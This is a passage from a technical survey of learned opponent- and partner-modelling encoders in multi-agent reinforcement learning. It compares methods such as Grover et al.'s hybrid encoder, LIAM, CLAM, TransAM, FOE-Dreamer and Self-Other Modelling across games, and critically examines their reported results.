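The decoder receives the embedding of the reference episode and imitates the positive episode, so both parts of the loss use the same pair. Grover and colleagues tried four values of λ between 0.01 and 0.5 and kept the one that worked best on held-out data. They compared this hybrid encoder with one trained only to imitate and one trained only to identify agents.

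### New pairings and new agents

Test episodes can differ from training episodes in two ways. *Weak generalisation* involves agents from training in new pairings, and tests whether an agent's embedding stays the same when the agent is paired with a different one. *Strong generalisation* involves agents that were absent from training, like the stranger in the cooking game.

To measure how well the embeddings separate agents, Grover and colleagues divided the average distance between embeddings of the same agent by the average distance between embeddings of different agents. A low ratio means tight, well-separated clusters, and a ratio of 1 means that the embeddings don't distinguish the agents. Their formula also counts each embedding's zero distance to itself, so with ten embeddings per agent, pure noise would give a ratio of 0.9 instead of 1.

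The first test of the encoders used RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling game between four-legged robots. Each robot observes 120 numbers describing the two bodies and chooses eight torques for its joints. The population had 25 agents, and every pair played ten matches of up to 500 steps. To test strong generalisation, the 25 agents were split into 15 for training, five for validation and five for testing. A classifier also predicted from two wrestlers' embeddings whether their match would end in a win, a loss or a draw.

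| Training of the encoder | Ratio, known agents | Ratio, new agents | Outcome accuracy, known agents | Outcome accuracy, new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Identification only | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Hybrid | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The ratios are about as low for new agents as for known ones, which is strong evidence that the encoder did more than memorize 15 wrestlers. Surprisingly, imitation produced tighter clusters than the triplet loss, which is designed to produce clusters. One possible reason is that the triplet loss depends on the difference between two distances, while the ratio divides one by the other.

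The accuracies are harder to interpret. They fall considerably for new agents, where imitation alone gives the best accuracy, 0.60. However, the five test agents played only 100 matches among themselves, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.56 is about four matches.

Grover and colleagues then trained new wrestlers by reinforcement learning against five of the agents. Some received the opponent's embedding as an extra input at every step, while the baseline had larger layers to make up for the missing parameters. All of them learned to win nearly every match against their five training opponents. Against five unfamiliar opponents, the wrestlers with embeddings won more often than the baseline, and the hybrid embeddings helped most. Performance fell when the researchers replaced the opponent's embedding with that of a random other opponent, so the wrestlers were using the information. In matches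 between the new wrestlers, those with hybrid embeddings beat the baseline 67 per cent of the time and lost 32 per cent.

### Speakers and listeners

The cooperative test was harder. A *speaker* sees the colour of a target landmark and sends a message in binary code. A *listener*, which doesn't know the target, has to move to it. Grover and colleagues disabled one or two of the seven bits for each speaker, which gave 28 different speakers, and then trained 28 listeners, each with two speakers. How a listener interprets messages therefore depends on the codes it was trained with. The encoder embeds the listeners so that a new speaker can choose messages its current listener will understand.

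The ratios were between 0.50 and 0.58 for known listeners with an unfamiliar speaker. They were between 0.82 and 0.86 for unseen listeners, so only a faint signal remained there. The encoder had trained on just 14 listeners, each with two partners. Identification alone gave the lowest ratio in both conditions, the reverse of the wrestling result.

A speaker with no embeddings earned an average reward of −18.99 with unfamiliar test listeners. A reward closer to zero means the listener ended up nearer the target. The reward was −17.75 with imitation embeddings, −17.68 with identification embeddings and −17.20 with the hybrid. All four speakers earned about −11.7 with training listeners, so the hybrid closed about a quarter of the gap between training and test listeners.

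Grover and colleagues also ended up with an easier problem than the one they had set out to solve. No method could train a useful speaker with all 28 listeners at once, so they kept the 14 that had earned the most reward in earlier training. They used six of these for training, four for validation and four for testing. The gain was modest, was reported without a margin of error, and was measured with only four of the better listeners, so it is weak evidence that the embeddings would help with listeners in general.

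### Embedding a policy's weights

If the modelled agent is itself a neural network, an encoder could in principle read its weights instead of its behaviour. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea, along with several encoders that read trajectories, on two small versions of poker. Kuhn poker has three cards and one round of betting, with 12 situations in which a player may have to act. Leduc poker has six cards and a second round of betting after a shared card is revealed, with 936 such situations.

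Most of Wang and colleagues' agents were untrained networks with random weights. The usual way of drawing random weights produced agents that behaved almost identically, so they drew the weights and biases from a wider distribution. They trained the encoders on 500 agents and tested them on another 500. A linear model then used each agent's embedding to predict its average payoff against a random opponent. The baseline always predicted the mean payoff of the training agents.

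A *weight autoencoder* compresses the list of weights W into a short vector and reconstructs the list from it. Its loss is the squared error ‖W − Ŵ‖², where Ŵ is the reconstruction. In both games its embeddings predicted payoffs no better than the baseline. Using the raw weights as the embedding was worse, with an error 17 per cent above the baseline in Kuhn and 10 per cent above it in Leduc.

But weights describe behaviour very indirectly. If two units in a hidden layer trade places, along with all their connections, the list of weights changes but the network behaves exactly as before. The units in a layer of 256, the size that Wang and colleagues used, can be ordered in more than 10⁵⁰⁰ ways. Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* that widely separated weight settings often give identical behaviour. A squared-error loss treats those settings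 as very different policies.

A *functional autoencoder* avoids part of this problem. It also reads and outputs weights, but its loss compares the action probabilities of the original and reconstructed networks in randomly chosen situations, so the decoder can output any weights that produce the same play. In Wang and colleagues' test, its payoff predictions still only matched the baseline.

The same approach has worked elsewhere, however. Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, trained an autoencoder of this kind on simulated control tasks. Their largest networks had about 100,000 weights. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Policies decoded from a single number did as well as those in the training data at this standard task, but only 39 to 78 per cent as well at a version that rewarded staying high on the slopes.

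These results are compatible with the poker result. Tenedini and colleagues selected their training policies from pools of 10,000 or more, compared with 500 for Wang and colleagues. They also measured how well the decoded policies performed, and a vector can contain enough information to reconstruct a policy even if its payoff can't be predicted from the vector with a linear formula. In any case, an observer can seldom inspect another agent's weights, and human players have no network weights to inspect.

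### Predicting payoffs and recognising players

Wang and colleagues tested two trajectory-based encoders. One was a reimplementation of the hybrid from Grover and colleagues. The other was a transformer with a purely contrastive loss. For this, the training program draws two trajectories from each policy in a batch, played against different opponents. For the embedding zᵢ of one trajectory and its partner zⱼ, the loss is

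−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/t) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/t) ]

The sum runs over every other embedding in the batch, including the partner. The function sim is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and t is the temperature, a constant. With 16 policies in a batch, each embedding has one partner and must be told apart from 30 others. If all the similarities are equal, the loss is 3.43. If the partner's similarity is 0.9, the others' are 0.1 and t is 0.1, the loss is 0.01. This loss compares an agent with the whole batch at once, unlike a triplet loss.

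Wang and colleagues ran both encoders on the two poker games and on two larger games, Liar's Dice and phantom tic-tac-toe. Liar's Dice is a bluffing game with about 1,000 situations. Phantom tic-tac-toe has about 500,000, and players can't see each other's moves. The payoff columns below give the reduction in squared error relative to the baseline. The identification columns show how often a linear classifier picked the right agent out of 500, where guessing would succeed 0.2 per cent of the time.

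| Game | Payoff, Grover encoder | Payoff, contrastive encoder | Identification, Grover encoder | Identification, contrastive encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 72.4% | 71.1% | 25.7% | 47.9% |
| Leduc poker | 32.3% | 27.8% | 38.9% | 57.8% |
| Liar's Dice | 67.2% | 56.6% | 76.6% | 89.5% |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 48.5% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 97.5% |

The Grover encoder was better at predicting payoffs in every game, and the contrastive encoder was better at recognising agents. Some of the gaps are small, and in Leduc the contrastive encoder had the lower payoff error in one of the three runs. The Grover encoder has a clearer advantage at predicting the payoff between two given agents. In Leduc, it reduced the error by 18.7 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for the contrastive encoder.

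Both embeddings did better on the Leduc task with a random opponent than a complete table of the agent's action probabilities, which reduced the error by only 22.0 per cent. The table has 2,808 entries, and a few hundred agents are probably too few to determine which entries matter when fitting a linear formula. An embedding of 128 numbers is easier to learn from, even though it contains less information.

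### Why the losses keep different information

Wang and colleagues suggest that the imitation loss helps with payoffs because it trains the embedding to encode action probabilities, which determine what an agent earns. The contrastive loss only trains the embedding to separate agents. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a vector, so anything encoded in the length can be lost.

If a wrestler always fights in a distinctive low crouch, an encoder trained to identify agents is likely to record the crouch. Recording it is less useful for imitation, because the crouch is already in the current observation, which the decoder receives. If the wrestler also steps back whenever an opponent pushes it, the decoder can't predict this from the current observation alone, so the embedding has to supply that information. But if the crouch already distinguishes this wrestler from all the others, recording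 the step back does little to reduce an identification loss, even if the habit decides matches. Telling 500 agents apart takes only about nine bits of information, and any stable differences between them can provide those bits.

Encoders trained with the two kinds of loss still learn much of the same information. The Grover encoder recognised Leduc players almost 200 times as often as chance, and both encoders were about equally good at sorting players into five levels of aggression. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the contrastive encoder is a transformer that processes a whole trajectory, including rewards, while the Grover encoder averages over single steps and doesn't take rewards as input. The Grover encoder's loss also includes the triplet term. Measuring how much of the difference comes from the loss would require an experiment that changes only the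 loss.

Imitation training scores one action at a time, so it can miss how policies diverge over many steps. Fraschini and colleagues point out that policies with nearly identical action probabilities can end up in very different states as small differences accumulate. A decoder that departs from the agent's choice on 1 per cent of steps will do so at least once in 99 per cent of 500-step matches. Fraschini and colleagues therefore train their autoencoder to match the states that a population of policies visits, instead of individual actions.

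Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, argue that contrastive losses tend to break the embedding space into isolated clusters, while reconstruction alone gives a smooth space with no useful order. They used a linear formula to predict the returns of new policies from their embeddings on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The error was 0.850 with embeddings trained only to reconstruct actions, and 0.201 when they added a loss that places policies with similar returns close together. But this loss uses the returns as labels, so the improvement isn't surprising. It also requires the observer to know the modelled agent's returns.

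### Shortcuts to identity

An encoder can identify agents very accurately without revealing much about how they make decisions. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to recognise chess players. Their loss pulls the embedding of each game towards the average of the same player's other games and away from the averages of the other 39 players in the batch. Given 100 games by an unknown player, the system identified the player from thousands of candidates 98 per cent of the time. But it has no decoder, so it can't produce a move in that player's style.

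A player's openings help identify them. Many players memorise a few openings and repeat them for years, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that these moves are more habit than fresh decision. They therefore also set up versions of the task that leave out the first moves of every game. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) instead trained a separate imitation model for each player and picked the player whose model best predicted the moves. Out of 400 players, it picked the right one 98.3 per cent of the time with every move from 100 games, but only 11 per cent of the time with the later moves of ten games. The second test used fewer games as well as leaving out the openings, so the missing openings can't account for the whole drop.

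Training a separate model for every player soon requires a lot of computing resources. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia et al., 2025) instead represents each of 47,864 chess players with a learned style vector. Each vector activates a different mixture of shared parameters, and the resulting network generates moves in that player's style. This applies the idea of a shared decoder on a much larger scale.

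*Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (Kang and Narasimhan, 2026) describes the shortcuts more generally. An encoder can often recognise an agent from the states it visits, or from how often it takes each action overall, without learning which actions it takes in which states. For example, an expert walking robot reaches speeds that a beginner usually doesn't, so the encoder can identify it by speed alone. This shortcut fails when the expert starts from an awkward position or a beginner happens to go fast.

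Kang and Narasimhan's tests with Hopper, a one-legged robot, show that an encoder can predict actions well without producing embeddings that reliably identify the policy. In the largest test, a transformer encoder trained to predict actions had a lower median error than their own method, 0.313 against 0.398. But a *probe*, a small classifier trained to name the policy from the finished embeddings alone, was right 76 per cent of the time with the transformer's embeddings and 100 per cent of the time with theirs. These figures are averages of only two runs, and the transformer's varied widely.

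Their method has no encoder. For each new episode, it starts with a blank vector and adjusts it by gradient descent until the decoder reproduces the agent's actions, so the vector has to capture how actions depend on states. This is slower than amortised inference, and it doesn't always help. On chess games from the website Lichess, the probe was right 50 per cent of the time with their vectors and 70 per cent with the transformer's.

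### Recognising an opponent and playing well against it

An embedding that identifies an opponent may not be enough for a player to know how to respond. Wang and colleagues tested this with a library of 450 agents whose payoffs against one another were known. For each of 50 new opponents, the program found the library agents with the most similar embeddings and used those agents' payoffs to choose a counter-strategy from the library.

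In Liar's Dice, the contrastive embeddings gave an average payoff of 0.351. Always choosing the library agent with the best overall record gave 0.343, and choosing the best agent for each opponent with perfect knowledge would have given 0.538. The embeddings achieved about 4 per cent of the possible gain. In Leduc they achieved about 1 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The Grover embeddings gave no advantage in either game, because their cosine similarities were nearly the same for every pair of agents. Wang and colleagues also trained a new measure of similarity to match the agents' payoffs, and it did no better. They concluded that the embeddings lacked the necessary information. However, their program could only compare embeddings, whereas Grover and colleagues' wrestlers learned how to use them through reinforcement learning.

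In *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020) trained acting agents with Grover and colleagues' encoder in four simulated tasks. Each task had five partners or opponents for training and five for testing. They estimated how much information the embeddings held about which of the five training agents was present, on a scale with a maximum of 1.61. In a task where both agents speak and listen, the Grover embeddings scored about 1.2. Those from a *variational autoencoder*, which outputs a bell curve for each dimension as ToMnet's bottleneck does, scored about 0.85.

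The extra information about identity didn't lead to higher returns. A second autoencoder, which receives only the ego agent's own observations, actions and rewards, scored about 0.7 in the same task. Yet across the four tasks, the agent that used it got higher returns than the one with Grover embeddings in over half of the comparisons. Separating agents still helped somewhat, since adding the triplet term to the first autoencoder raised returns in both speaker-listener tasks, with both known and new partners. But in those tasks, the two methods that receive the partner's own observations and actions did badly with new partners.

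## Modelling an agent from one's own partial observations

Most of the encoders described so far take as input a recording of what the modelled agent saw and did. During a game, a player usually can't see what its partner sees, and often can't see what its partner does. But the player always has a record of its own observations and actions, which contains indirect evidence about the partner. For example, if a pot in the cooking game has gained an onion that the player didn't add, the partner probably put it there.

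One of Papoudakis and Albrecht's autoencoders used only this record. In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) introduced Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), which restricts the encoder's input in the same way but uses the partner's data as a prediction target during training. This is possible because a developer training in a simulator can record what every agent sees and does, even if the trained agent will never have access to such recordings.

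### Predicting what the partner sees and does

LIAM's encoder is an LSTM. At each step t it takes the ego agent's observations so far and its actions up to the previous step, and outputs an embedding:

zₜ = f(o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The decoder takes only zₜ. It outputs g(zₜ), a reconstruction of the modelled agent's current observation o′ₜ, and a probability for each action that the modelled agent might be taking. If a′ₜ is the actual action and the episode lasts H steps, the loss is

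L = (1/H) Σₜ [ ‖g(zₜ) − o′ₜ‖² − log p(a′ₜ | zₜ) ]

If there are several other agents, LIAM treats them as one combined agent, so the decoder's output grows in proportion to their number. (A later method, POAM, applies the scheme to teams.)

ToMnet's prediction net receives the current state of the maze along with the embeddings, so the embeddings can leave out anything visible in that state. LIAM's decoder doesn't receive the current state, so LIAM's embedding has to encode the partner's current situation as well as its habits. The embedding changes at every step even though the partner's policy stays the same.

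The ego agent's policy, π(a | oₜ, zₜ), takes the agent's own observation and the embedding as input. After training, the developer discards the decoder, and the ego agent needs only its own record to play.

### Training with data that is absent at run time

Data available in training but not at run time is often called *privileged information*. LIAM uses it only to train the encoder and decoder. A standard *actor-critic* algorithm trains the ego agent's policy at the same time. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network that estimates future reward. Both receive the embedding zₜ, but Papoudakis and colleagues block the reward gradient from reaching the encoder, so actor-critic training treats zₜ as a fixed input.

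*VariBAD* (2019), a method for adapting to unfamiliar tasks that has a similar encoder, gives the reasons for blocking this gradient. Sending it through the encoder was usually unnecessary, and blocking it made training considerably faster, removed the need to weight the two losses against each other, and kept their gradients from interfering. The separation also let Papoudakis and colleagues use a higher learning rate for the encoder and decoder than for the policy.

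The drawback is that the reward can't train the encoder to focus on what matters for the game. The encoder will store any detail of the partner's observation that lowers the reconstruction error, whether or not the ego agent can use it. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) still blocks the gradient and discards the decoders, although LIAM struggled in the paper's games with more complex rewards.

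A developer can also give privileged information to the critic, because the critic is not needed after training. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, show that this doesn't bias the policy's gradient, whichever signal about the state the critic receives. Critics given well-chosen signals worked as well as or better than critics given the full state. *Informed POMDP* (2023) instead used privileged information as a prediction target for a single agent's model of its environment. The agent often learned faster and reached a better policy, but it did worse in some environments.

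### How close LIAM comes to full information

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three games:

- In *double speaker-listener*, two agents each have to reach the landmark that matches their own colour. Each agent can see its partner's colour but not its own, so they have to exchange messages.
- In *level-based foraging*, two agents collect food on a 20 × 20 grid, and some items need both agents. The ego agent sees four squares in each direction, or at most 81 of the 400 squares, while its partner sees the whole grid.
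- In *predator-prey*, the ego agent is the prey and has a limited view. It loses a point if two or more of the three predators catch it together but gains one if a single predator does.

Each game had ten fixed policies for the other agents, built from hand-written rules, trained networks or both. The program picked one at random for each episode without identifying it to the ego agent. Papoudakis and colleagues compared the methods listed in the table, all of which used the same actor-critic algorithm.

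| Method | Input at run time | Training task for the agent model |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | Modelled agent's trajectory | Reconstruct the modelled agent's observations and actions |
| LIAM | Ego agent's trajectory | Reconstruct the modelled agent's observations and actions |
| VariBAD | Ego agent's trajectory | Predict the ego agent's own observations and rewards |
| Classification | Ego agent's trajectory | Name the modelled agent's policy |
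| Contrastive | Ego agent's trajectory | Match it to the modelled agent's trajectory from the same episode |
| No agent model | Ego agent's trajectory | None (reward alone trains a recurrent policy) |

In all three games, LIAM's average return over five training runs was closer to the full-information agent's than to that of the agent with no model, and in some cases it nearly matched the full-information agent's. The agent with no model was a reasonably strong baseline because its recurrent policy could still pick up a partner's habits implicitly.

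LIAM has two advantages over that baseline, a prediction task and the partner's data, and the data seems to matter more. VariBAD also has a prediction task, but it uses only the ego agent's data and earned less reward than LIAM. Papoudakis and colleagues tested six altered versions of LIAM in double speaker-listener. The version that predicted the ego agent's own next observation and action instead of the partner's performed worst.

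The other five versions also did worse than the original. One reconstructed only the partner's observations, and another only its actions. Two more removed either the observations or the actions from the encoder's input. The last was a variational version with a penalty like the one in ToMnet's bottleneck. Papoudakis and colleagues think this penalty removed too much information, and weakening it brought no important benefit. They ran these comparisons in only one game, the one where they had tuned the learning rates and network sizes.

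The ego agent met the same ten policies in testing as in training. The results therefore show that LIAM can identify which of these policies its partner is following and what that partner is doing, but not how well it would perform with a policy it hadn't met in training.

### Why an agent's identity is often not enough

The classification baseline was trained on labels identifying the partner's policy, which LIAM did not have. It performed nearly as well as LIAM in double speaker-listener, where partners use clearly different codes for the colours. In the other two games, the classifier could not tell the policies apart, and the ego agent received lower returns.

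Even a classifier that perfectly identified a partner's policy, such as always going to the nearest food, wouldn't tell the ego agent where the partner is when it is out of sight. LIAM's embedding can hold an estimate of the partner's position, because the decoder is trained to reconstruct what the partner sees.

The ego agent's policy also has more to learn when it is given a label. In double speaker-listener, it has to learn what each message means for each label. Papoudakis and colleagues tested this by combining every way of sending messages with every way of moving, which produced 100 partners instead of ten. LIAM's lead over the classifier grew considerably. Its embeddings for each partner fell into several clusters, which Papoudakis and colleagues suggest may correspond to different colours and messages. If so, the embedding already includes what the message means, and the policy doesn't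 have to work it out from the partner's identity.

The contrastive baseline also did worse than LIAM, probably because of a shortcut in its training task. Its encoder had to match the ego agent's trajectory to the partner's trajectory from the same episode. In foraging, when the ego agent sees its partner, both agents' observations include the partner's position. That position is enough to match the trajectories, so training does little to make the encoder store anything else.

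### How an agent infers its own colour

LIAM can extract information that the ego agent never observes. In one episode of double speaker-listener, the ego agent is red, and its partner's observation includes that colour as three numbers, with a 1 for red and a 0 for each of the other colours. When the decoder reconstructs this observation, it also estimates the ego agent's colour.

At the start, all three numbers are close to 0.3. A squared-error loss encourages this when there is no evidence, because guessing one third for every colour gives an expected error of 0.67, while guessing 1 for one colour and 0 for the others gives 1.33.

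By step 7 the estimate favours blue, and the ego agent heads for the blue landmark, which is the wrong one. Meanwhile it sends various messages and observes how its partner moves in response. After the tenth exchange the estimate has switched to red, and it turns towards the red landmark.

Each of the ten partners pairs one code for sending messages with one way of responding to them, which is probably why the partner's movements are informative. The ego agent knows which messages it sent, so the partner's response gives a clue to which partner it is and therefore what its messages mean. This would also explain why returns fell when Papoudakis and colleagues removed the ego agent's actions, which include its messages, from the encoder's input.

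One episode can't establish that the ego agent is asking questions. The agent samples its actions from its policy, so some of the variety in its messages may be chance. Ten steps into an episode, however, the decoder could identify both the partner's action and the ego agent's colour more than 90 per cent of the time. Predictions of the other agents' actions were less accurate in foraging and predator-prey, where those agents are often out of view.

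LIAM can't learn anything about a partner whose actions don't affect the ego agent's observations. Its embedding then represents only an average over all the partners the ego agent might have. Even when a partner's actions do affect those observations, two partners may produce the same ones. *SLICR* (2026), which trains a similar encoder to predict other agents' current and future actions, notes that an encoder limited to local history may not be able to distinguish different strategies.

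Camera images would also be difficult, because a reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally and most pixels have nothing to do with the partner. Training LIAM also requires the partner's observations and actions. A simulator can supply them for artificial agents, but nobody can record exactly what a human partner perceives.

### Contrastive learning without the partner's data

In *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Chang and colleagues (2024) removed the need for the partner's data. Their encoder, CLAM, uses only the ego agent's observations during both training and play.

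The training program cuts two random windows from each episode in a batch of past episodes. A contrastive loss of the same form as the one for poker players pulls together the embeddings of windows from the same episode and pushes apart those from different episodes. The partner keeps one policy for a whole episode, so that policy should affect both windows. The program also blanks out some steps in one window of each pair, so the encoder has to match the pair with less evidence.

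The encoder is a transformer followed by *attention pooling*, which takes a weighted average of the steps and learns which ones to weight more heavily. When Ma and colleagues replaced attention pooling with a plain average, like the one Grover and colleagues used, returns fell in every test.

CLAM was tested in foraging, in predator-prey and on two maps of the combat game StarCraft, where one member of the ego agent's team follows a policy designed to undermine it. CLAM earned the highest returns in all four settings, ahead of LIAM, and its returns were at least 28 per cent higher than those of an agent with no model. On the StarCraft maps it won about three times as often as that agent.

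That agent used a plain reinforcement learning algorithm, and Ma and colleagues don't describe it as having any memory. Part of the gain may therefore come from having any summary of the past, even one that doesn't describe the partner. The same doubt applies to their test of predicting actions in predator-prey. A small network given CLAM's embedding and the current observation correctly predicted the predators' actions about 20 per cent of the time at the start, 50 per cent after ten steps and over 70 per cent after 30. When given only the current observation, the network stayed below 50 per cent, but it had no access to earlier steps.

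A more direct test used a probe to identify which of the ten predator policies was present. The probe was right 60 per cent of the time within the first ten steps, compared with less than 40 per cent for a version of CLAM trained without the blanked-out steps. The gap narrowed later in the episode, so the blanking mainly helps the encoder recognise a policy early, when that is most useful to the ego agent.

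CLAM's training signal is still only loosely tied to the partner's policy. Two windows from one episode share more than that policy. In foraging, for example, they also share the two agents' skill levels, which the encoder could use to match the windows. With ten policies, about one in ten pairs of episodes that the loss pushes apart will also involve the same policy. This looseness may be why the embeddings cluster only weakly. The ratio of distances within a policy to distances between policies was 0.89 after ten steps and 0.74 after 50. Grover and colleagues measured about 0.22 for their wrestlers, though in a different game and with access to the wrestlers' own trajectories.

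CLAM's lead over LIAM is also hard to reconcile with the contrastive baseline's poor results in LIAM's own tests. The two contrastive methods match different things, and CLAM uses a transformer where the earlier baseline used a recurrent network. These two papers don't show whether the partner's data stops being useful once the encoder is good enough.

### Transformers that reconstruct the partner

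*TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) keeps LIAM's prediction targets but replaces its recurrent network with a transformer. The transformer takes the ego agent's rewards, actions and observations as separate items in a sequence. It can attend directly to any earlier step in its window, whereas an LSTM has to carry information from earlier steps forward in its hidden state.

Wallace and colleagues tested TransAM in predator-prey, foraging, a navigation task for three cooperating agents, and the cooking game Overcooked. They trained each method five times. TransAM matched or exceeded an "oracle" agent that received the other agents' actual observations and actions, and LIAM performed about as well as TransAM. The oracle's performance is therefore not an upper bound, because the oracle is also a trained agent and training may not find the best way to use the extra information.

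TransAM's largest lead was in Overcooked, where it also learned to predict its partner fastest within an episode. It predicted its partner poorly in foraging and barely improved on the other methods there.

Predicting a partner's actions more accurately does not always lead to higher returns. A method that combined imitation with a contrastive loss predicted actions at least as well as TransAM in three of the four games, yet it had the lowest returns in most of them. LIAM predicted actions less accurately than that method but had much higher returns. Altered versions of TransAM show a similar pattern in the navigation task.

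| Version of TransAM | Return | Accuracy in predicting actions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −48.76 | 85.7% |
| Reward, action and observation merged into one item | −48.94 | 78.7% |
| Trained to predict actions but not observations | −49.93 | 72.1% |
| Average over all steps instead of the latest embedding | −49.37 | 61.7% |

Accuracy varies by 24 percentage points, but the best and worst returns differ by only about 2 per cent. Averaging over all steps gave the least accurate predictions but not the lowest return. Wallace and colleagues report no margins of error, so the order of the returns could easily be noise.

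### Defending a network against an unseen attacker

Computer security is a natural use for these encoders, because an intruder tries to stay hidden. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender for a test network of eight computers running real software, with simulated users. Every five seconds, the defender receives data such as the number of alerts on each computer. It can then isolate or reboot a computer, monitor it more closely, set up a decoy, or wait. It never sees the attacker's actions, and ordinary users can also trigger alerts.

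The defender's right response depends on the attacker. Du and Kiekintveld wrote two attack programs. The cautious one withdraws from a computer at the first sign of a decoy, so decoys drive it off effectively. The opportunistic one carries on if the target looks valuable, and the defender has to cut it off.

As in LIAM, a recurrent encoder reads only the defender's own recent observations and actions. During training, a decoder predicts the attacker's next action and which computer it will target, and the test network supplies the labels. After training, the defender uses only the encoder.

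Episodes on a running network are slow, at about eight minutes each, so the defender practises mostly inside a *world model*, a learned simulation of the network. An encoder limited to local data suits this arrangement because it can compute a new embedding from the defender's imagined observations, which the world model generates, without an imagined attacker trajectory.

Du and Kiekintveld trained each version of the defender for three days with five random seeds. They compared these versions with Rainbow, a standard algorithm with no world model, and with hand-written rules. Scores closer to zero are better.

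| Defender | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| Without a separate component for user activity | −62 | −48 |
| Also without the opponent model | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow | −102 | −76 |
| Hand-written rules | −138 | −88 |

FOE-Dreamer's losses were about half of Rainbow's, but the opponent model accounts for only part of the difference. Against the cautious attacker, a version without the opponent model or the user-activity component already closes 24 points of the 54-point gap. The opponent model closes another 16, and the user-activity component closes the last 14. Against the opportunistic attacker, the opponent model contributes 10 of the 38 points. Scores varied a lot between seeds, and the opponent model's contributions against the two attackers are only about 1.8 and 1.3 times their standard errors, so the evidence that it helps is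 suggestive at best.

While the encoder was still uncertain which attacker it faced, the defender sometimes switched back and forth between isolating and rebooting a computer, which disrupted users for no benefit. Du and Kiekintveld tested the defender only against the two attackers it had trained against, not against a new kind of attacker or one that learns from the defender's behaviour.

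## What the embedding is trained to predict, and when it helps the policy

The encoder in FOE-Dreamer learned to predict an attacker's next action and target, whereas LIAM's encoder learned to predict what a partner sees and does. Papers often call such an embedding a representation of the other agent's "intention", but they use the word for different things. In the cooking game, "intention" could mean any of the following.

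| Prediction target | Example |
|---|---|
| Next action | The partner will step left |
| Current observation | The partner can see a clean plate behind the wall |
| Future state | In five steps, the partner will be at the counter with a plate |
| Goal from a known list | The partner is making tomato soup, not onion soup |
| Effect on the ego agent's reward | The ego agent will earn points in the next ten steps |

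Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues argue that the best target depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can predict the opponent's next action wins, and predicting later states adds little because one round doesn't affect the next. In chess, the opponent's next move is worth knowing, but strong play also depends on where the pieces will be many moves later. Wang and colleagues' comparison of poker encoders also suggests that the choice of target matters, since the encoder best at recognising players was not the best at predicting their payoffs.

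### Finding a goal with one's own policy

If the ego agent knows every goal the other agent might have, it only has to pick the right one. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self-Other Modelling, which searches for the goal that would make the ego agent's own policy act as the other agent just did.

The policy π(a | s, z_self, z_other) takes two goals as inputs: the ego agent's own goal and its current guess at the other agent's goal. When the other agent takes an action a′, the program views the state from that agent's position, s′, swaps the two goals and computes

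L = −log π(a′ | s′, z_other, z_self)

After each action, gradient descent adjusts the guess z_other ten times to reduce this loss, while the policy's weights stay fixed. The guess starts with equal weight on every goal. The method has no encoder, so it is slower than amortised inference, and it took longer to train than the methods Raileanu and colleagues compared it with.

The swap assumes that the other agent would act as the ego agent would in its place. It also assumes that the other agent knows the ego agent's goal, because it puts the ego agent's true goal in the input meant for a guess.

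Raileanu and colleagues first tested the method in a cooperative coin game. Two agents move around an 8 × 8 grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each agent has one colour as its goal and can't see the other's. At the end, both receive

R = (coins of the first agent's colour)² + (coins of the second agent's colour)² − (coins of the remaining colour)²

where each count includes the coins that either agent collected. If the pair collects all eight coins in their two colours, they earn 16 + 16 = 32. If they also pick up the four remaining coins, they earn only 16. An agent that doesn't know its partner's colour can't tell which of the other two colours to avoid.

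Two of the baselines learned to predict the partner's next action and were right about half the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing among five actions. Yet both collected as many coins of the harmful colour as of the partner's colour. A step to the left is probably easy to predict without knowing which coin the partner is heading for. Agents with Self-Other Modelling collected clearly more of the partner's coins than of the harmful ones, and earned more than every baseline. They still favoured their own colour, whereas agents that were told the partner's goal collected both useful colours equally.

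The comparison favours Self-Other Modelling because it is given the list of possible goals and a policy input for its estimate of the other agent's goal. The other methods had to learn that a hidden colour mattered.

In a competitive game, two agents gathered ingredients for recipes that needed some of the same scarce items. Self-Other Modelling won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against the baselines, but lost by a wide margin to agents that knew the opponent's recipe. Its lead over the baselines was smaller in a game where one agent holds a door open for the other. In that game, an agent has to learn both roles before it can use its own policy to explain the behaviour of a partner in either role.

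Across the three games, the method identified the other agent's goal in about 60 to 80 per cent of episodes. Raileanu and colleagues counted a guess as correct only if it stayed correct until the end of the game. In the coin and recipe games, 80 per cent of the correct identifications came within the first five steps.

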